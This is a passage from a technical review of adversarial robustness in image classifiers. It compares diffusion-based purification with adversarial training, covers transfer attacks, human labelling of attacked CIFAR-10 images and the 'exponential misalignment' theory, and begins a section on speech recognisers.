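where $d$ is a distance and $\alpha(t)$ a weight. Gradients can then start from many points along the chain instead of only from the classifier at its end. To save memory, they store the intermediate images and rebuild one segment of the computation at a time. They report that DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet compared with earlier attacks.

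DiffPure's result for small L2 perturbations has held up much better. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 79.45% with their stronger attack. The L-infinity budget allows changes about three and a half times as large in L2 norm, so an L2 attacker can change the image far less.

### What the purifier does to an image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals. This contradicts the usual explanation that the diffusion model removes the perturbation and brings the image back towards the original. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, the average L2 distance from the clean originals rose from 1.149 before purification to 3.078 afterwards, and the largest change to a single value rose from 8/255 to about 69/255.

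Structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look to a person, fell from about 0.965 to between 0.80 and 0.87, depending on the denoising method. Purification also increased the distance from the original image without the initial noise, with deterministic denoising, with random noise in place of the attack, and on ImageNet photographs. Only the FID improved, from 0.209 to 0.183, which means that the purified images as a group were slightly more like clean images, even though each was further from its own original.

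To find out where the robustness comes from, Liu and Wei fixed the purifier's random numbers. With a fixed noise draw $\xi$, the purifier becomes an ordinary function, and for a small perturbation $\delta$ of a clean image $x_0$,

$$f_\xi(x_0+\delta) \approx f_\xi(x_0) + J_\xi(x_0)\,\delta$$

The first term is the purified clean image, called the anchor point. The Jacobian matrix $J_\xi$ describes how the purifier stretches or shrinks small changes around it.

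In one experiment, many perturbed copies of the same image were purified. Their average distance from their centre was 1.004 before purification. It shrank to 0.241 when all copies were purified with the same noise draw, but grew to 3.282 when each copy had a new draw. Measured as variance, the purifier's noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the perturbation did.

Liu and Wei conclude that DiffPure's measured robustness has two sources. The first is randomness, which moves the anchor point so far that a perturbation computed for one random draw usually fails on another. When they computed attacks for one fixed draw and tested them on a different one, accuracy was 77.4%. The second is compression, which shrinks the set of images the attacker can reach around each anchor point, so that set is less likely to cross a decision boundary.

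They isolated the effect of compression by using the same noise draw for the attack and the test. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under ordinary PGD with fresh noise and 59.3% with EOT added. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%, but they lacked the computing power for full gradients and used BPDA instead, so the true figure could be much lower.

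Across the three denoising methods in the table, all run with fixed noise, stronger compression went with higher robustness. The compression rate is the size of a random change after purification divided by its size before, so a lower rate means stronger compression.

| Denoising method | Compression rate | Robust accuracy with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| No initial noise, random denoising | 0.195 | 34.9% |
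| Initial noise, random denoising (as in DiffPure) | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| Deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.9% |

More noise also helped up to a point. With 10 noise steps, the standard method had a rate of 0.552 and almost no robustness. With 300 steps, the rate fell to 0.185 and robust accuracy reached 40.2%. The best setting, 200 steps without initial noise, reached 46.5%. Liu and Wei are cautious about the 300-step results because very long chains may mask gradients even when the noise is fixed.

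FID did not predict robustness. The deterministic method improved FID the most but was the least robust. This weakens the expectation that better image generators will automatically be better purifiers.

The shrinkage from 1.004 to 0.241 applies to random perturbations, not attacks. Independent uniform noise of up to 8/255 on each of 3,072 values has a typical L2 length of $\sqrt{3072/3}\times 8/255 \approx 1.004$, which matches the starting radius. Perturbations from PGD attacks shrank much less, keeping about 80% of their length on images where the attack failed and 99% where it succeeded.

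The purifier's Jacobian explains the difference. Over 90% of its singular values, the factors by which it scales changes in different directions, were below 0.25, but 1.3% were above 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, that leaves about 40 directions in which the purifier enlarges a change. Random noise is spread over all directions, so most of it disappears, but an attacker can concentrate on the directions the purifier enlarges. Liu and Wei describe compression as reducing the attacker's effective budget, but their figures suggest that it mainly reduces the number of directions an attacker can use.

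### Whether fresh randomness counts as a defence

The 23.7% figure assumes an attacker who knows the noise in advance. Whether that is a fair test depends on what an attacker should be allowed to know. Let $c_\xi(x+\delta)$ be 1 if the defence classifies the attacked image correctly with noise $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\min_\delta\, c_\xi(x+\delta)\right] \;\le\; \min_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[c_\xi(x+\delta)\right]$$

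On the left, the attacker sees the noise and chooses a separate perturbation for each draw, while on the right, the attacker must choose one perturbation before the draw. Fresh randomness can therefore only help the defender. Liu and Wei's 23.7% is an estimate of the left side and Li and colleagues' 45.83% of the right, though their set-ups differ somewhat. Both estimates are upper bounds because a better attack could lower either.

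One argument for fresh randomness is that a deployed system can draw its noise after the image arrives, so no real attacker can know it. Unlike a secret design, noise that hasn't been drawn yet can't leak, and cryptography also allows secret keys. On this view, the left side describes an attacker with an impossible power. Liu and Wei don't claim otherwise, since they aimed to measure robustness separately from randomness.

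They object to treating the EOT result as the full answer. EOT finds a perturbation that works on average over many draws, and the test then uses a single new draw, so they regard it as an attack on a slightly different system. The gradients from EOT had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of an attacker who knows the draw. This is weak evidence against EOT, because an attacker who can't know the noise should target the average, and the best perturbation for the average need not resemble the best one for any particular draw. A better reason for caution is that robustness estimates under EOT kept falling as people computed gradients more accurately.

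Robust accuracy also does not show how a randomised defence fails, because the usual test runs the defence once per image. A robust accuracy of 46% could mean that the defence always classifies 46% of the images correctly, or that it classifies every image correctly 46% of the time. The difference matters if an attacker can try again. If the defence classifies an attacked image correctly in 90% of runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

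Majority voting reduces this problem. The defender purifies the image several times with different noise and returns the most common answer. If only one wrong class competes with the correct one, taking eleven votes raises accuracy from 60% to about 75% on an image that single runs classify correctly 60% of the time, but lowers it from 40% to about 25% on an image they classify correctly 40% of the time. Voting helps with images that single runs usually get right and hurts with the rest, so its net effect on robust accuracy depends on how many images are in each group.

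With enough votes, the defence gives nearly the same answer every time. Repeated attempts no longer help the attacker, but the defender loses the benefit of being unpredictable. Testing also becomes more reliable, because expectation over transformation (EOT) then attacks almost the same average that the defence uses. Randomised smoothing takes this kind of vote over noisy copies of the input, which makes its certificates possible.

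Voting multiplies the computation needed for a defence that is already slow, though denoising in fewer steps could offset this. Li and colleagues found that the deterministic denoiser still had 41.41% robust accuracy with one step instead of 100, and its clean accuracy was 91.80%. Eleven votes with the one-step version would need about a ninth as many calls to the diffusion network as a single run of the original.

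### The defenders' replies

Supporters of purification have mostly accepted the stronger attacks and designed purifiers to withstand them. Lee and Kim proposed one that runs the diffusion model eight times and gradually changes the noise level. It reached 55.82% accuracy under their attack with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, nine points more than DiffPure.

ADBM addresses the mismatch between the images a diffusion model sees in training and those it has to purify. An ordinary model learns to turn noisy clean images back into clean images, but a purifier receives noisy attacked images. Li and colleagues fine-tune the model on attacked images. With $\epsilon$ for the random noise, $\epsilon_a$ for the perturbation and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's estimate, their loss is

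$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t^d, t) - (\epsilon + c_t\,\epsilon_a)\right\|^2$$

where $x_t^d$ is the noisy attacked image at step $t$ with part of the perturbation already removed, and $c_t$ is a weight that falls to zero as $t$ does. Without the term $c_t\,\epsilon_a$, this has the same form as the usual loss for a diffusion model. The extra term teaches the network to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

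Li and colleagues report that ADBM achieves an average gain of 4.4% over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under their own full-gradient attack, with similar clean accuracy. They also tested attacks that transfer from other models and attacks that only query the system, and report that ADBM does much better than adversarial training against kinds of attack that neither was trained on. But ADBM loses some of purification's original appeal because its developers have to generate attacks to train the purifier.

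NADD uses much more noise than DiffPure. To preserve the image's content, Nguyen and colleagues steer the early denoising steps towards a random point near the input. The point lies in a ring around the input, far enough away that the result should not copy the perturbation. They switch the steering off before the last steps. When they left it on until the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation.

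The diffusion model in NADD needs fewer than 38 steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients. They report 59.52% robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 and 60.01% with WideResNet-70-16 under PGD with EOT. NADD reached 85.24% under BPDA with EOT. It processes an ImageNet photograph in 1.08 seconds on an H100 chip, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's eight-run purifier.

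These results are better than DiffPure's under a serious attack. But nobody has reported an attack designed for NADD's steering, which Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work. They suspect that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks" that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, part of the gain may come from the difficulty of estimating gradients, the same effect that inflated DiffPure's figure.

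The claim that NADD set an ImageNet record is weaker. NADD reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, while the four adversarially trained models it was compared with reached between 28% and 39%. However, the billion-parameter ViT-g had already reached 71.0% under the same attack and budget. In addition, AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual denoising with a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest, using attention weights to set how much each visible patch contributes. Small perturbations changed these weights considerably, so the model relied on distant, dissimilar patches and reconstructed the image badly. Dou and colleagues prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error that rises with the square of this change. Their purifier adjusts the input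 to reverse the change, and a second version also trains the purifier with a classification loss. They report the best results so far on four image datasets under adaptive attacks. However, the method optimises the input during classification, which RobustBench's rules don't allow.

### Vulnerabilities shared between purifiers

A company could keep its purifier secret so that attackers couldn't compute its gradients. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how much this would help. They attacked a small stand-in purifier with only three denoising steps, using 40 steps of PGD and five noise draws per PGD step, then tried the resulting images unchanged on eight other purifiers. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image. The test used 500 ImageNet-style photographs that all the systems had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

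The attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average, or 79.5% if the average excludes the unprotected classifier. Success rates ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%, and the rate against DiffPure was 63.6%. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone succeeded against DiffPure on only 6.0% of images.

Other recent attacks also transferred well from the same stand-in. DiffAttack succeeded on 60.0% of the images defended by DiffPure. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, succeeded on 53.0%.

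In Nie and colleagues' own ImageNet test at the same budget, about 60% of the images that a ResNet-50 with DiffPure classified correctly survived an attack with full access to the purifier. Only 36.4% survived the transferred attack, although that attacker never used DiffPure. The two tests used different images, but the gap suggests that the original evaluation was too weak on ImageNet as well.

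Wang and colleagues argue that defences with the same goal have similar weaknesses, so attacks computed on one public purifier can work against many private ones. Their success depends heavily on which purifier the attacker uses. Attacks computed on an averaging filter worked against other simple filters but succeeded on only 7.4% of images purified with DiffPure.

Attacks transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers than between purifiers. Direct attacks on four such classifiers succeeded on 14% to 42% of images, but transferred attacks succeeded on only 5.8% on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to purifiers because they all protected the same ordinary ResNet-50, which the attacker knew completely, while the adversarially trained models were different networks. A secret purifier in front of a secret classifier should be harder to attack than these figures suggest,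 though nobody tested that case here.

### Comparison with adversarial training at the same budget

Nguyen and colleagues collected results for purifiers and adversarially trained models with the same classifier architectures. The table gives their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first row shows the best of the three adversarially trained models of each size. The PGD attacks on the purifiers use EOT.

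| Defence | WideResNet-28-10, PGD | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | WideResNet-70-16, PGD | WideResNet-70-16, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 66.01% | 63.38% | 69.97% | 66.56% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.06% | 51.13% | 66.06% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.82% | 70.47% | 56.88% | 70.31% |
| NADD | 59.52% | 71.09% | 60.01% | 70.98% |

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the lower figure for each defence is the better estimate. By that measure, NADD is about 4 points behind adversarial training with the smaller classifier and 6.5 points behind with the larger one, even though the two newer purifiers score higher than adversarial training under AutoAttack alone. NADD is almost 14 points behind the best adversarially trained model, a larger network that reaches 73.71% and was trained on far more generated images.

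With an L2 budget of 0.5, purification does as well as adversarial training. For the smaller classifier, the lower of the two figures is 78.80% for the best adversarially trained model, 79.45% for DiffPure and 81.03% for NADD. For the larger one, all three are between 82% and 83%. These purifiers were not trained on L2 attacks, whereas Nguyen and colleagues note that the adversarially trained models were trained for the specific norm used in each test.

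### Where the four views part

The most basic disagreement is over which attacks a defence has to withstand. Adversarial training gives the best results against a known kind of perturbation within a known budget. Supporters of purification care more about unanticipated attacks. ADBM's results suggest that purification keeps some advantage against these under stronger tests, although DiffPure's original lead over adversarial training on L-infinity attacks did not hold up.

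People also disagree about how much to trust a purifier's measured robustness. The best attacks on the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues now give results within hundredths of a percentage point of each other, while DiffPure's measured robustness fell by about 25 points in two years. Critics expect similar drops for the newer purifiers. Supporters can point out that the tests of ADBM and NADD already include full gradients and many noise draws. An adaptive attack designed for NADD would help to settle this, but whether robustness that comes from fresh randomness should count depends on the threat model, and no experiment can decide that.

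Scaling and purification both now use diffusion models, which raises the question of when to use them. Those who favour scale use them before deployment to generate training images, which requires the computation only once. Purification runs them on every input, which is slower but protects classifiers that are impractical to retrain.

Sceptics of scale doubt that larger networks or more generated images can close the remaining gap in robustness with a realistic amount of compute. If some attacked images no longer have a clear right answer, part of that gap comes from the test, and no defence could remove it.

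## Why robust accuracy trails clean accuracy

The gap between clean and robust accuracy may come from attacked images that no longer have a clear right answer. It may also come from a conflict between the two kinds of accuracy, or from networks assigning images to classes in ways that people would not.

### The records side by side

With ordinary training, the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 100%, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen much more slowly. The table shows the main improvements, measured with AutoAttack or a slightly stronger attack.

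| Step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.8 |
| First adversarial training with PGD (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 |
| TRADES loss (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.8 |
| Extra unlabelled photographs (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 |
| Larger network and extra photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 |
| 50 million generated images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 |
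| 300 million generated images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 |
| Vision transformer and generated images (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.8 |

An early edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed a best result of 65.87% in November 2020. In April 2026, the 73.71% model, published about two years earlier, was still first on RobustBench. The best listed result therefore rose by less than 8 points in more than five years.

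The second entry shows that a small gain can disappear under a different attack. It adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their means, to the 73.71% model after training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, an apparent record. An attack that used BPDA to get past MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model.

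The last row of the table comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, not the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own model. The result is plausible because a vision transformer has no unusual component that would make gradients useless, but it hasn't had the scrutiny that top leaderboard entries get.

The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is also smaller, at 4/255. The most robust model in the list that Croce and colleagues last updated in March 2025 had 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy, a gap of 19 points. In 2020, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 34.96% robust and 64.02% clean accuracy, a gap of 29 points. The billion-parameter ViT-g, which is not in that list, reached 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy, a gap of 13 points.

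On both datasets, some robust models now have higher clean accuracy than a standard undefended network. ViT-g beats the list's ordinary ResNet-50 by more than 7 points on clean images, and Wu and colleagues' transformer beats the undefended WideResNet in the table by one point. The robust models are much larger and trained on far more images, so these comparisons don't show that a model can be made robust without losing clean accuracy.

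### The argued trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues argued that high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy can be incompatible, however much data there is. Suppose, for example, that an input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 1,000 weak features, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 1,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.032, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

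An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1. A classifier that averages the weak features then misclassifies almost every input. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the conflict. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a clean −1 input. A strong feature of +1 still occurs among clean −1 inputs, but only in 5% of them, compared with 95% of the attacked +1 inputs. Every combination that the attacker produces is therefore at most 19 times as common among attacked inputs as among clean inputs of the other class. If a classifier answers +1 for such a combination, it is right on the attacked input and wrong on the clean one, so

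$$\text{robust accuracy} \le 19 \times (1 - \text{clean accuracy}).$$

With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 19%.

In Prach and Lampert's example, by contrast, a perfectly robust classifier existed and the learner only lacked the data to find it, so more data would help there but not here. Real photographs could resemble either example, or some could resemble each. If people can still recognise nearly all attacked images, then a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist and the trade-off is a problem of learning; otherwise, no amount of training will remove the trade-off.

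The TRADES loss, which many of the best CIFAR-10 models use, treats the trade-off as something to adjust:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for image $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much an attack can change the probabilities, regardless of the label. A network that gave the same probabilities for every image would make the second term zero, but its clean loss would be high. The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean loss and stability.

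### How far data eases it

When Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 50 million generated images, raising the weight $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, as the theory predicts. But robust accuracy barely changed, peaking at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$. The best value depends on the architecture, since Wang and colleagues had found that 5 was best for WideResNets.

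More data improved both clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images in the training data. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, so the figures are probably a little higher than AutoAttack would give.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
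| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 points between the first row and the last. The first row is an unusually poor starting point, because transformers overfit small datasets easily and Wu and colleagues didn't stop training early. Still, a conflict like the one in the 1,000-feature example would allow both to rise only if the classifier had been doing badly at both. A shortage of data seems to have caused most of the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training used to produce on CIFAR-10.

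Larger models and longer training also raised both clean and robust accuracy. With 2,000 epochs of training, moving from the base to the large transformer raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 94.75% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training the large transformer for 10,000 epochs gave 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, the figures in the record table. If an epoch is the usual 50,000 images, that model processed 500 million images during training, as many as the model with 73.71% robust accuracy.

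Clean and robust accuracy still conflict to some extent. Combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one measures this conflict directly, because the combination can give more weight to either. In the list kept by Croce and colleagues, a combined system called MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The best robust network on that list has the same architecture as MixedNUTS's robust half and reaches 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The combination therefore gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The trade-off is worse on ImageNet, where it gains about 2.6 points and loses about 1.1.

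Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on corrupted images, which clean accuracy doesn't measure. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three trained against L-infinity attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog lowers contrast, and the adversarially trained models may have learned to ignore faint differences in brightness because an attacker could overwrite them. Adversarial training can still raise average accuracy across many kinds of corruption. One large L-infinity model averaged 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for a smaller undefended network.

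### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images their best model got wrong to find out whether the scaling law's ceiling near 90% was a flaw in the formula or a limit of the task. Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images, stating low or high confidence for each, and then labelled the clean originals. They worked in batches of 100 over several days with no time limit. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth participant.

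People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and every participant's accuracy dropped by at least 21%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, which gave an average of 90.46%. The same assumption gave 85.31% for GPT-4, which had labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly.

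An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the model and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked image of a horse looked like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

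Without the 727 invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between the model and people stays at about 17 points. Invalid images can explain why a perfect score isn't possible, but they account for only about 28% of the model's current errors. The other 72% are on images that at least some participants could recognise.

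The estimate of human accuracy has several weaknesses:

- All three participants belonged to the research team, and three people are too few to measure how much individuals differ.
- The attack targeted the model, not the participants. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't show how people would do if somebody attacked their perception directly. Human accuracy under such an attack could be much lower.
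- The sorting rule partly guarantees its own result. It removes images because people failed on them, so human accuracy on the remainder has to rise.
- The model's increase is pure arithmetic. It had misclassified all 727 images, and removing any other 727 of its errors would also have given 79.49%.

The model also misclassified 632 images without any attack, for a clean accuracy of 93.68%. AutoAttack normally attacks only images that the model first classifies correctly, so these 632 may have been included unaltered among the 2,629. Some of the invalid images could therefore be photographs that were unclear from the start.

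The participants' results support this. An estimate of 90.46% over 10,000 images means that they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly on average. Their accuracy on the clean versions was therefore about 85% if the 25% drop is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. By the same method, people would score only 96% or 97% on the whole test set without any attack. So of the 9.5 points between people and a perfect score, roughly 6 come from the attack and 3 to 4 from images that were already hard.

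Bartoldson and colleagues see the match between the human estimate and the formula's ceiling as support for both. It is weaker support than it looks. They convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their training runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The main formula gives a minimum loss of 0.48 and a robust accuracy ceiling of 89.8%. A more complicated formula that fits all the data gives a minimum loss of 0.52 and a ceiling of 86.8%. The human estimate also depends on which images the attack happened to produce.

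Whether an image is still valid after an attack depends on the attack and the model it targets. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones. Images made to fool ordinary networks mislead people only when they have very little time to look. A different attack within the same budget might change what people see in some of the other 9,273 images, so 727 is not an upper limit on the number of test images that an attacker could make invalid.

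Removing the 727 images from the benchmark, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, would also be unfair to other models, because attacks on those models produce different images. A better solution, which they also recommend, would be to limit attacks to changes that leave the correct answer visible. But that limit is harder to define than a norm.

Adversarial training may suffer from the same problem. In one example, the weaker attack used in training made an image of a horse look partly like a dog, but the network still had to learn it as "horse". If this is common, some of the training data has wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this result as preliminary.

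### Exponential misalignment

The invalid images account for less than half of the model's errors. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that networks are vulnerable because they confidently assign an enormous range of images to each class, nearly all of which look like noise to people. On their account, any photograph of a dog is therefore close to some image that a network confidently classifies as a cat.

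They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images to which it gives that class with high confidence:

$$PM_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an image, $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $p_0$ a threshold, usually 0.9. To collect samples from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, stopping as soon as it passes the threshold.

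They measure the size of the set by its dimension, in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their $D$ principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The second measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension $d$, the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first for a fraction $\mu^{-d}$ of the samples. With 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is over 10% farther away than the first for about 15% of samples, while with 500 dimensions this practically never happens. This measure needs a huge number of samples in high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

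| Images | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Undefended WideResNet on CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | not measured |
| Undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | not measured |
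| CLIP at full image size (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. For CLIP, they defined the set as images whose vectors closely match a caption's vector. The result was about the same for the caption "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

The theory predicts that more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and that a random image should be farther from a manifold of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from zero to 73.71%, and found clear trends in the predicted directions. The squared L2 distance from random noise to the manifold was about 600 for the lowest dimensions and close to zero for the highest. Robust ImageNet networks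 with at least 70% clean accuracy showed the same trends.

People can also recognise samples for horse, dog and deer from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, while all the samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy look like noise. Those three classes have the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140. But even the best networks' samples had only a limited resemblance to real images, and the main directions in which they varied were hardly closer to those of photographs than expected by chance.

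### How much the dimensions explain

The measurements don't yet establish what causes the correlation. One difficulty is the meaning of "dimension". If a network's output changes smoothly, any image above the confidence threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. In the strict sense, the set of images above the threshold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for both robust and undefended networks. The reported numbers describe how the collected samples spread out, which depends on how Salvatore and colleagues collected them.

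Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum of 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make an undefended network classify noise as a cat, the changed samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio stays near that maximum. A short distance therefore nearly guarantees a high measured dimension, so finding that both predictions hold is not strong independent evidence.

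The fixed confidence threshold is another problem, because robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to the correct class of a CIFAR-10 photograph, while undefended ones often assign 95% or more. At a threshold of 0.9, most ordinary photographs of cats fall outside a robust network's own cat manifold. Halving all of a network's raw scores would lower its confidence and shrink its manifolds without changing its answers or its robust accuracy. Differences in confidence could therefore explain some of the trend across the 18 networks. This objection is weaker within a single network, where the classes with the lowest dimensions were also the recognisable ones.

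Salvatore and colleagues do not measure human and network recognition in the same way. They use photographs to represent what people recognise as a cat, but people also recognise drawings, silhouettes and very noisy pictures. The set of images that people recognise as a cat is surely larger than the set of photographs, though probably still far smaller than the set that a network classifies as a cat.

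It is also unclear that low dimension is necessary for robust accuracy. The title claims that it is, and a simple geometric model supports the idea. If the manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random, the expected squared distance from a random image is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the typical radius. In simulations with 3,072 values per image, this fell from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 for the highest. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. And the most robust networks have squared distances of around 600, yet AutoAttack still fools them on more than a quarter of the images. An attacker doesn't need to reach a region of 90% confidence. Any wrong class with a slightly higher score is enough.

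Robust accuracy depends only on images very close to the test photographs, which are a negligible part of all possible images. In principle, a network could classify all of those correctly and still classify random noise as a cat with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues may be right that, in practice, training that produces robust accuracy also prevents such errors, but robust accuracy does not logically require this.

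### What would separate the two explanations

The two explanations are compatible. If invalid images limit robust accuracy, a network could reach that limit and still make some errors, which people would make too. People should find many of the attacked images easy to classify if misaligned categories cause the errors. The human study includes 727 invalid images and 1,902 valid ones, so misalignment or some other fault in the networks currently accounts for more of the errors than invalid images do.

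Repeating the study on each new record-setting model would show whether that is changing. As networks improve, the share of their errors that people also make should rise if the test itself is limiting accuracy, and stay low if networks keep relying on cues that people don't use. The study would need more participants from outside the research team, with unattacked images mixed in without their knowledge. It should also exclude images that the model got wrong before the attack.

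Another test is to lower the attack budget from 8/255 to 4/255, where people should mislabel far fewer attacked CIFAR-10 images. If robust networks still made many errors, invalid images could not be the reason. CIFAR-100 is also informative because its gap is much larger, with 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy for Wu and colleagues' best model. Many of its 100 classes are similar, so small changes might more often change which class people see. Nobody has yet measured how many attacked CIFAR-100 images people can still label correctly.

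Testing the misalignment theory requires an intervention, because none of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the dimensions of its manifolds. Researchers could train networks to give low confidence to noise-like images, keep the architecture, data and attack the same, and check whether robust accuracy rises on images that people find valid. They would also need to set the confidence threshold separately for each network, for example so that each manifold contains half of the correctly classified photographs. If the dimensions fell but robust accuracy didn't improve, high dimension would be a symptom of fragility, not its cause.

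## Whether the gains carry over to speech

Almost all the evidence so far comes from images. Larger speech recognisers also resist attacks somewhat better, and generative purifiers block many attacks on speech. However, most tests of audio purifiers assumed the attacker didn't know about the purifier, and purifiers did much worse in the few tests that dropped this assumption.

### What differs from images

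A recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that tracks air pressure over time. At a common rate of 16,000 numbers per second, a ten-second sentence has 160,000 numbers, slightly more than a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Recordings also vary in length, while most image models expect inputs of a fixed size.

Many speech systems first convert the waveform into a spectrogram. They cut the waveform into short overlapping pieces and use a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency in each piece. The spectrogram is a grid of time against frequency that a network can process like an image. A purifier can clean either the waveform or the spectrogram. The attacker normally changes the waveform, because that is what the system receives.

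A classifier's single label is either right or wrong, but a transcript can be partly right. The usual measure is the word error rate,

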